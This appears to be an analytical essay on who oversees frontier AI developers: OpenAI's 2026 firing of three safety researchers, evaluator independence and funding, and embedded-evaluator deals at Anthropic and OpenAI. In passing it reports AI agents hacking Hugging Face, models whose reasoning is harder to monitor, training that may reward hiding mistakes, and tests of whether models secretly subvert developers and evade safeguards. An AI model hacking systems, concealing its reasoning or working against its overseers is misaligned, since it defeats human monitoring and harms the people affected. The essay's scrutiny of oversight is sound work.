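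Employees often know about a problem long before any director does, and they can refuse to work on a project or tell others about the problem. OpenAI's staff showed their power in 2023, when most of them wanted the same outcome and they acted together. A few safety researchers who think a release is too early are in a much weaker position, particularly if objecting will lower the value of their own shares.

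For years, OpenAI made it expensive for former employees to criticise it. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024 that the company had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the terms. The company then told former employees it wouldn't enforce them. In July 2024, Anthropic said it was removing the non-disparagement terms it had used in some severance agreements.

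The threat worked even though OpenAI never carried it out, because someone who might lose most of their savings has good reason to stay quiet. Outsiders would take that silence to mean that former staff had no complaints. Outside scrutiny had a rare success here, since the company dropped the terms soon after a reporter published them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said they had worked within the norms of the time, and at least two of them believe OpenAI dismissed them because of their safety work.

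Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the company had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He suspected the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

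Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he was accused of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers' open letter said he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

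Wang says the company gave her access to an executive's mailbox for recruitment and that she repeatedly asked to have that access removed, according to GeekWeek's *Wielki spór w OpenAI*. She says that when she opened a confidential message by accident, she told her manager and the IT department.

The letter also denied that the three were the source for a press article about OpenAI's new, harder-to-monitor model designs. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes it as saying that their contacts with outsiders took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the top executives).

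OpenAI rejected this version. In a statement of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an internal investigation had found clear violations and a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also promised to keep working with outside assessors. It gave no more specific reason for the firings, saying that it generally kept employment matters private.

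Outsiders can't tell from the two sides' statements which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential information or someone's private messages. The researchers may be right that the company used minor breaches as an excuse. Both could also be partly true, for example if the researchers had broken a rule that managers rarely enforced. OpenAI both investigated and decided the outcome itself, so its conclusion can't settle the question for anyone who already doubts the company.

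Earlier dismissals add to those doubts. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that the leak was a pretext and that the company was reacting to security concerns he had taken to the board. Repeated accusations of leaking don't prove a pattern of retaliation, though, since any company with valuable secrets will sometimes dismiss people for leaking them.

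Whoever is right, remaining employees who don't know which conversation led to a colleague losing his job may avoid all such conversations. Balesni reported that some former colleagues were afraid to speak and wondered whether anyone was reading their private messages. An evaluator whose contract promises access to staff could then find that nobody wants to talk.

The three urged OpenAI to make sure people can monitor its models, to support open discussion with the wider safety field, and to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, and in November it signed agreements with embedded evaluators. The dismissals did not end that programme, although Korbak had feared they might end the work with METR. It is not yet known whether employees speak to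 these evaluators as freely as he did.

### Stronger checks inside the company

An internal audit function could help with the shortage of information. Jonas Schuett proposes one in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work and report to the board instead of the managers responsible. If a developer had promised to audit every powerful model within a month of its first internal use, the internal auditors would list the models that staff had used, look up the dates, and tell the board how many audits were late. The directors would not have to rely on the people who had missed the deadline for that figure.

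Internal audit is common in other industries. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, though Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, withdrew a similar proposal in 2013. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that managers may capture it, and that auditors can report only the failures they recognise. An auditor trained in accounting might confirm that a safety test took place without noticing that it was too easy. Internal audit also wouldn't help if the board knew of a problem but was afraid to act. Even so, well-documented findings might have helped OpenAI's directors persuade the staff in 2023.

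Another proposal is to prevent management from dismissing the head of safety on its own. European Union law protects a bank's head of risk this way by requiring the board, in its supervisory role, to approve the removal. The Safety and Security Committee could have to approve it at OpenAI, and the board's safety and risk committee could at Anthropic. The head of safety could then recommend a delay without worrying that the chief executive would replace them for it.

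Managers can get around this protection by keeping the head of safety but taking away the team. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has been distributing the work of its Preparedness team, which anticipated catastrophic risks, among other groups. Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended this as a way to integrate safety more deeply with research and model development. He may be right, since people who build a model can fix its flaws sooner than a separate team can. But spreading out the work makes it harder to find one person who can tell the board that a model isn't ready. A rule that protects the head of safety should therefore also require the committee's approval for large cuts to the team's staff or computing power.

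Neither proposal would have covered Balesni, Korbak or Wang, who didn't run the safety team, but protected channels to outsiders might have. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Anonymity works much better for a single warning than for an investigation like METR's, where the evaluator has to ask follow-up questions and the company knows who is answering them.

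For that kind of work, written permission would be more useful. A company could name the employees who may talk to each evaluator, list what they may share without asking, and appoint someone to decide unclear cases within a day. Before it dismissed one of those employees over these contacts, a committee independent of management could examine the evidence. The company could suspend the employee's access during the review, so a real leaker would gain little from the delay. The committee might still uphold the dismissal and keep its reasons confidential, but someone other than the accuser would have read the evidence.

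This would take some time and money, and it could embarrass managers who had acted too quickly. It would also protect behaviour that whistleblower laws may not cover, since an engineer who explains a test result to an evaluator usually isn't reporting wrongdoing.

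## What happens when a company chooses and admits its own evaluators?

A company has to let an evaluator in before its engineers can explain test results to them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats whether to admit an evaluator as the company's decision. It says developers bring in outside assessors when they expect to learn something useful, and choose how deep the assessment goes based on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications.

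Letting a company choose and admit its own evaluators can work well, because the company knows which of its models is getting close to a dangerous ability and can save scarce specialists from testing the others. Some outside work is meant to help the company rather than check it. The Forum describes assessors who design a test in a field where the company lacks expertise, and the company can reasonably choose them itself. Choosing the evaluators is harder to justify when the company presents their report to the public as independent scrutiny. Of the four levers, the powers to select and admit evaluators matter most here, because they affect even an evaluator that takes no money.

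### Why an unpaid evaluator might soften a report

Imagine a non-profit that expects to review a developer's models four more times over the next two years. Its staff have drafted a sentence that will embarrass the developer, and they think that publishing it would raise their chance of losing all four reviews by 20 percentage points. On average, the sentence would cost them

0.2 × 4 = 0.8 of a future review.

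Evaluators may tone down a blunt sentence without any thought of money, because they sincerely believe that a good chance of doing another review would benefit the public more. The same reasoning will apply at the next review, when they will again have later ones to protect. An evaluator that always reasons this way could keep its access for years without ever publishing the kind of finding that makes access worth having.

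There is direct evidence that concern about outsiders' future access affects reports. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their inquiry at OpenAI into the Hugging Face break-in. At the time, two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

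They worried that developers might not invite anyone at all, so even an evaluator who never wanted to return to OpenAI could have shared that worry. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Some evaluators depend more than others on their relationships with developers. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, wrote notes on outside risk assessment, and a reader compared evaluators' position with that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning, but replied that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers. Losing them would be "a bummer", he said, but would not threaten the organisation's existence. It would do much more harm to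 an evaluator whose main product is tests of unreleased models. Readers of an evaluation would therefore benefit from knowing how much of the evaluator's work would stop if the developer under review never invited it back.

### Refusal can hide a bad result

A developer that expects a bad result can avoid it by not allowing the test. How well this works depends on how the evaluator interprets the refusal. Suppose an evaluator asks ten developers for access, and two of them are hiding a serious problem. If a refusal doesn't change the evaluator's prior estimate, it will still think there is a 20% chance that a developer that refuses has a problem. A developer that knows it has one would much rather be judged by that estimate than let the evaluator find out.

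The evaluator should become more suspicious of developers that refuse. Suppose that eight of ten developers are sound and two have problems. Six of the sound developers accept, while the other two refuse because they want to protect trade secrets. Both developers with problems also refuse. Two of the four that refused have problems, so the chance that a developer has problems rises from 20% to 50% once it refuses. But the other two have done nothing wrong, and it would be unfair to them if the evaluator gave all four a failing mark.

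Shlegeris describes this as a choice between marking developers down for secrecy and giving a best estimate of the danger. Penalizing secrecy gives developers a reason to disclose more, but they can use the resulting marks to discredit the evaluator, particularly among their own staff, who know more than the evaluator does. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers on safety, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

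An evaluator could avoid some of this by publishing the refusals without turning them into a score. It would list what it asked for, when it asked and what the developer allowed, mark the rest as unknown, and let readers draw their own conclusions. This works only if the evaluator is free to name developers that refuse a request, or agree and later back out.

METR's Frontier Risk Report was a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR agreed that any participant could leave without explanation or a public announcement until that company had approved the use of its non-public information. All four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and then left. The option to leave may also have helped persuade cautious companies to join, since they could agree to an unfamiliar process without committing to its result. That trade-off is reasonable for a first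 attempt, but a permanent system with the same rule would lose the participants the public most needed to hear about.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of a different system there.

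The trial covered 473 factories. About half kept the old system of choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so more honest auditors can't fully explain the difference.

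Factories in the new system also had a reason to pollute less, because they could no longer count on a false pass. They cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with how much factories differ from one another. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The improvement might have been much smaller without the repeated measurements, because auditors who don't expect to be checked can still save effort by making up numbers.

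### Drug studies and their sponsors

The money can also matter when the testers are scientists with reputations to protect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the evidence on this for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by sponsor.

Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, the first ratio would imply about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones. The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual standards of method, and were somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets the treatment. But their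 conclusions agreed with their results less often.

This is weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat trial, because nobody assigned sponsors at random. Manufacturers may put more money into products that are likely to work. They can also influence a study without falsifying anything, for example by comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. A reader who checked only whether the researchers carried out the study properly would miss this.

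### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result suggests that the same evaluators can produce better reports when someone else hires them. The Cochrane review gives a reason to examine which questions evaluators were allowed to ask, as well as how well they answered them. For example, an AI evaluator could test a finished model flawlessly when the danger was in how the company had used an earlier version.

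The effects are probably not the same size for AI evaluators. Gujarat auditors sold factories the reports their regulator required, which few other people would ever read. METR takes no fee and publishes under its own name for researchers who are keen to find mistakes. It would be a serious error to assume that AI evaluators miss violations at the rate the Gujarat auditors did. The Cochrane figures are a closer comparison for paid evaluations, but drug companies often design and write up the studies they sponsor, while many AI evaluators control their own methods.

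Parts of the Gujarat system would also be hard to copy. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit. Evaluators have no comparable instrument for deciding whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is "very low". A second evaluator could still repeat a sample of the first one's tests on the same model, which would catch careless or invented results even if the two disagreed about what the results meant.

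Random assignment needs several qualified candidates for each job. There are only a few dozen evaluators, many of them specialists, so a draw across the whole field might send a cybersecurity group to test a model's knowledge of virology. A draw among three groups that could all do the work is more realistic, though some specialities may not have three. Random assignment would also achieve little if the developer could refuse the group selected. The law required Gujarat's factories to be audited, but most AI evaluators still need the developer's invitation.

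### Who pays the evaluators?

AI evaluators disagree about whether to charge the companies they assess. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for this work. Donations fund most of its activities, and according to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. Commitments may be spread over several years, so this figure is not METR's income for those months.

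METR's supporters include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK's AI Security Institute and The Audacious Project, which raises money for large charitable projects. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR can't accept donations that employees of leading AI developers make or direct. This rule blocks one way a developer's wealth could reach its evaluator, but METR also receives money from pooled funds, whose original donors are harder for outsiders to trace.

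METR doesn't take fees from developers, but it does accept free access and tokens. In the Hugging Face inquiry, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. That is a lot for six days on site, but only about 0.6% of the commitments METR had just raised, so METR could probably have paid for the credits itself. It couldn't have bought everything else that OpenAI provided. OpenAI raised the limits on how fast the investigators could use its models and gave them a version, which they called crucial, without the filters that had been blocking their questions about hacking. Refusing fees removed one way for OpenAI to influence METR, but OpenAI still controlled the tools and the data.

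Apollo Research takes the opposite view on fees, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should get a fair market price for their work and that evaluation should develop like larger, established industries. Apollo won't accept fees that depend on the outcome, and it refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company must withdraw from its evaluation.

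Apollo has a financial interest in arguing that evaluators should be paid, but there is a good case for it. If evaluators had to work for nothing, only those with rich donors could do it, so having few funders would mean having few evaluators. Charities would also be funding expert work for very profitable companies. But Apollo's rules can't stop a company from paying in full for a harsh report and hiring a different evaluator the next year.

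Besides fees and donations, there is a third option, which researchers tested in Gujarat: auditors received proper pay that didn't depend on the factory's goodwill. Developers could pay into a common fund that someone else used to hire evaluators. This would address Apollo's complaint about unpaid work and most of the worry about fees, but a company could still refuse to admit an evaluator.

### Three engagements in 2026

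The terms of access can vary a lot even for one evaluator, as they did for METR in 2026. METR assessed four developers for the Frontier Risk Report. METR and Redwood then investigated the Hugging Face incident and, in a partly overlapping project, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face inquiry | Review of OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
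| Period | 16 February to 16 March | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 21 July to 11 August |
| Access | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information | About 1,300 records of agents' work, 1.2 million message-board entries, and nine researchers, but not the main model | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff |
| Company's power to edit | Each could redact its own non-public information, but none could veto the report | OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI could redact sensitive information |
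| Could the evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes | Yes, generally in wording agreed with OpenAI | Not independently |
| Published | Full report, 19 May | Full report with redactions, 26 August | Broad summary, 22 October |

The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had the least control over the final text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor changes for accuracy or to add information. It considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements in which it had to submit some reports for approval. But it had already made allowances for the companies. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough, and the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

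METR's wording covers more than the weak and irrelevant claims that a careful writer would leave out anyway, since a claim could be quite relevant and still not "particularly" so. METR attributes these decisions partly to its need for good relationships. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Shlegeris explains that a developer has less reason to share private information if the evaluator will use it to rank the developer below a rival. But a ranking is one of the most useful things such a report could give a customer or regulator.

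In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI controlled what the investigators could ask. The day before the agreement, METR had published ideas for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough investigation would let outsiders run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators got interviews and, eventually, nearly complete records, but they couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either.

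The agreement covered seven questions. Six were close to METR's proposals, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not examine the questions that matter most for preventing another incident: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned response was adequate.

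The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI first provided about 80 selected records, then about 200 more when the investigators asked. The investigators then submitted a draft that explained why they couldn't reach confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it, saying that assembling the data would take substantial extra time.

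After the second visit, the investigators warned that their records covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis, put the share at about 30%, and invited them back. On the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 records, including some the investigators already had. The final set covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the attack.

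The investigators' right to describe what data was missing probably helped them get it. If they had reported that their review covered only 30% of the activity, few people would have been reassured, so OpenAI had a reason to fill the gap. OpenAI deserves credit for doing so while its own investigation was unfinished, and part of the delay may have been the time it took to find the data. Without that right, an evaluator might have published confident conclusions from the first 80 records.

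Wijk and colleagues also corrected the report and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they paraphrased others. They marked the paraphrases and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions without the text noting it.

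According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators had not seen OpenAI's 37-page account before it came out on the same day as their own 91-page analysis. Checking that account was also outside their agreement. The simultaneous release could easily give the impression that they had confirmed OpenAI's version.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also appeared, complained about its narrow scope. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. The same reader praised the investigators and wanted the law to require inquiries after severe incidents, with powers like those of America's transport accident investigators. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return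 twice when its access was insufficient. Both points seem right. The report is much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but the company still decided which questions it would answer.

The third engagement is the hardest for outsiders to assess. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left OpenAI's premises, according to CNA. They described the access as deep. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

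There were good reasons to keep much of the 61 pages private, because a detailed account of how to evade a monitoring system could help someone do it. But that doesn't justify stopping evaluators from saying that they had to leave something out. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed a finding that affects our conclusions" would barely help an attacker, and readers would know to be more careful with the summary. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

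Shlegeris calls it "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, when an assessor uses private facts to reach a public conclusion that readers can't check. Sometimes this is the only way to tell the public anything. But readers then have to rely on the evaluator's independence much more than if they could see the evidence, and in the third engagement they had less information to judge that independence.

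### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Evaluators that depend on a company for access can still criticize it publicly. In May 2026, METR published a critique of Anthropic's report on the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Much of the disagreement was about a survey of how staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

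METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's original evidence, but more evidence had become available since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument was harsh, but it gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw the model.

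METR also published two versions of the review. One assessed the report as Anthropic first submitted it, and the other accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended that readers use the first. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic could have corrected the problems METR found, and the public would have seen only a sound report and a milder review. Other evaluators could easily adopt this protection against a company's power to edit its report after a review.

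The May review wasn't METR's first. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. It again provided an unredacted version for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published that March. That review was more favorable and found the evidence generally clear. A reviewer needs to see both versions to judge whether the public one is misleading.

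Anthropic invited METR back after METR's public criticism in May. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. One of those sections covered automated research, which was also the subject of METR's critical review.

Not every evaluator could do the same. METR is well known and has plenty of money from other sources, and people would have noticed if Anthropic had dropped it straight after a bad review. A new group with Anthropic as its only client would not have that protection. It might also need Anthropic's approval to publish, because the company reserves the right to require this of evaluators it hasn't worked with before. METR's finding was also easy for Anthropic to accept, because the company could fix a survey without delaying a product. An evaluator that concluded a finished model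 was too dangerous to release would be asking Anthropic to give up much more, and would have more reason to wonder whether it would be invited back.

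## What access and freedom do embedded evaluators have?

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for months, so it can follow up a strange result without waiting for another invitation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Embedded evaluators were the first step he proposed, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and Anthropic promised to take that step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

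Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. According to Reuters, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Neither promise specified what a company could still cut from a report.

### The letter's five conditions

Evaluators soon published terms of their own. On 18 September, an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out what it would take for embedded evaluations to be credible:

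1. Developers don't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment depends on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
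4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one on one. The only exceptions protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

More than 100 people initially signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. Employees of METR, SecureBio and Transluce signed in a personal capacity, so some signatories' employers stood to gain from the access the letter demands. But the letter also calls on evaluators to turn down business and disclose their ties, which could cost them money.

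The first condition allows ordinary fees. The third gives developers a lot of discretion, because almost any detail of how they train their models could count as intellectual property.

### The dispute over trade secrets

Less than a month after the pledges, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies still wanted strict editorial control. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

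The companies feared leaks to rivals. METR works with several developers and could be an easier target for thieves than they are. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

One measure under discussion was for the developer's employees to watch the embedded teams at work. This might prevent leaks, but an engineer who wants to tell an evaluator that her team rushed a safety test is unlikely to do so in front of a colleague. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That rule would cause few problems if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other groups could take its place.

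The hardest disputes arise when a trade secret is also evidence of danger. For example, a company might find a training method that makes its model much better at programming but also rewards it for hiding mistakes. An evaluator couldn't fully explain the danger without describing the method, which rivals would want to copy. A source who told Reuters about past dealings with developers said such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions.

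Anthropic replied that the claim about seeking control didn't accurately describe "all" of its discussions, so the claim may be accurate for some of them. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI still redacts confidential material, though it said evaluators could disclose major redactions. Both companies confirmed that they wanted some control, though the anonymous sources may have overstated how much.

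### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees got company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR pays for its own work.

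Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Architecture is a model's design, including how its parts connect and pass information. The letter would allow Anthropic to protect customer data, but it makes no exception for architecture, which can matter a great deal for safety. For example, some designs might let a model do more of its reasoning without putting it into words, which would leave people with less to monitor.

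Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when there is a strong reason to. METR may therefore need Anthropic's permission to see the details it is worried about. If METR published a list of its requests and Anthropic's answers, outsiders could judge how often this exception hinders METR's work.

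METR has more freedom over what it publishes. It can report on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic can't veto a report. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the passage said.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and Reuters reports that those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access.

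SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic wants to check first that a new partner can keep secrets and has the necessary skills. But SecureBio has to criticise Anthropic's work while hoping that Anthropic will move it up a tier. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by writing down in advance what a newcomer must do to move up, and leaving the newcomer's findings out of the criteria.

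In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that employee-level access brings "employee-level volume", and that a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up. Krell gives no evidence about METR in particular, but the three investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents often missed key details or were overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

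METR doesn't attribute its autumn reviews of Anthropic's risk report to the embedded team in its list of publications, and the first review came out only five days after Anthropic announced the programme. So it is too early to know what the extra access has revealed, or how Anthropic will use its right to redact.

### Accenture's Faculty

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought in 2026. Anthropic announced the partnership on the day the letter came out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty will test models and their safeguards, try to make models misbehave (red-teaming), and assess whether the models do what their developers intend.

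Accenture's business with Anthropic breaks the letter's rule against other significant business. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, the report could hurt sales at Accenture, its parent company. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer, according to Accenture. These ties don't show that Faculty has softened any finding.

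Anthropic also pays for the evaluation. It says the work is too urgent to wait for a better system and that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The letter permits a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. But Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include financial independence from the company, and Clubic points out that paying Accenture is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

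Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes the purpose as building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture's announcement refers more broadly to AI safety, so the combined investment of at least $2 billion may not all go toward evaluating Anthropic.

Accenture has some advantages. It knows how businesses use AI, which a research non-profit may not, and it has the staff to build a large team. It is also less likely than a small evaluator to need the fee, since an investment of $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. The partnership isn't exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Faculty can also work for other developers. The business group is the bigger problem, because Accenture could afford to lose the evaluation work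 and still want to protect its sales of Claude services.

Faculty could be useful as a technical contractor whose results METR or a public institute then checks. Its results alone would be weaker evidence that Anthropic is safe. In September, the companies were still working out what Faculty could see and publish. A month later, Anthropic said its other partners had more limited access and publication rights than METR.

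### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, shortly after California sued it over incidents involving its AI agents. Depending on the evaluation, the four firms may see source code, training data, monitoring systems, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

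Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that comes to about 500 working days, compared with 18 that the three Hugging Face investigators spent on site. Apollo will test four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement:

- OpenAI's training didn't reward models for subversion.
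- Strong tests don't bring out subversive behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted subversion when staff used them.
- If a model planned subversion, its reasoning would give it away.

The first of these questions concerns training, which the Hugging Face investigators couldn't examine. Apollo will publish two reports on its results, including what it couldn't assess.

METR's main job is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities, but only for that run and within agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones. METR had written that evaluators should ideally be able to use the company's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying similar questions would. The two have also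 tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

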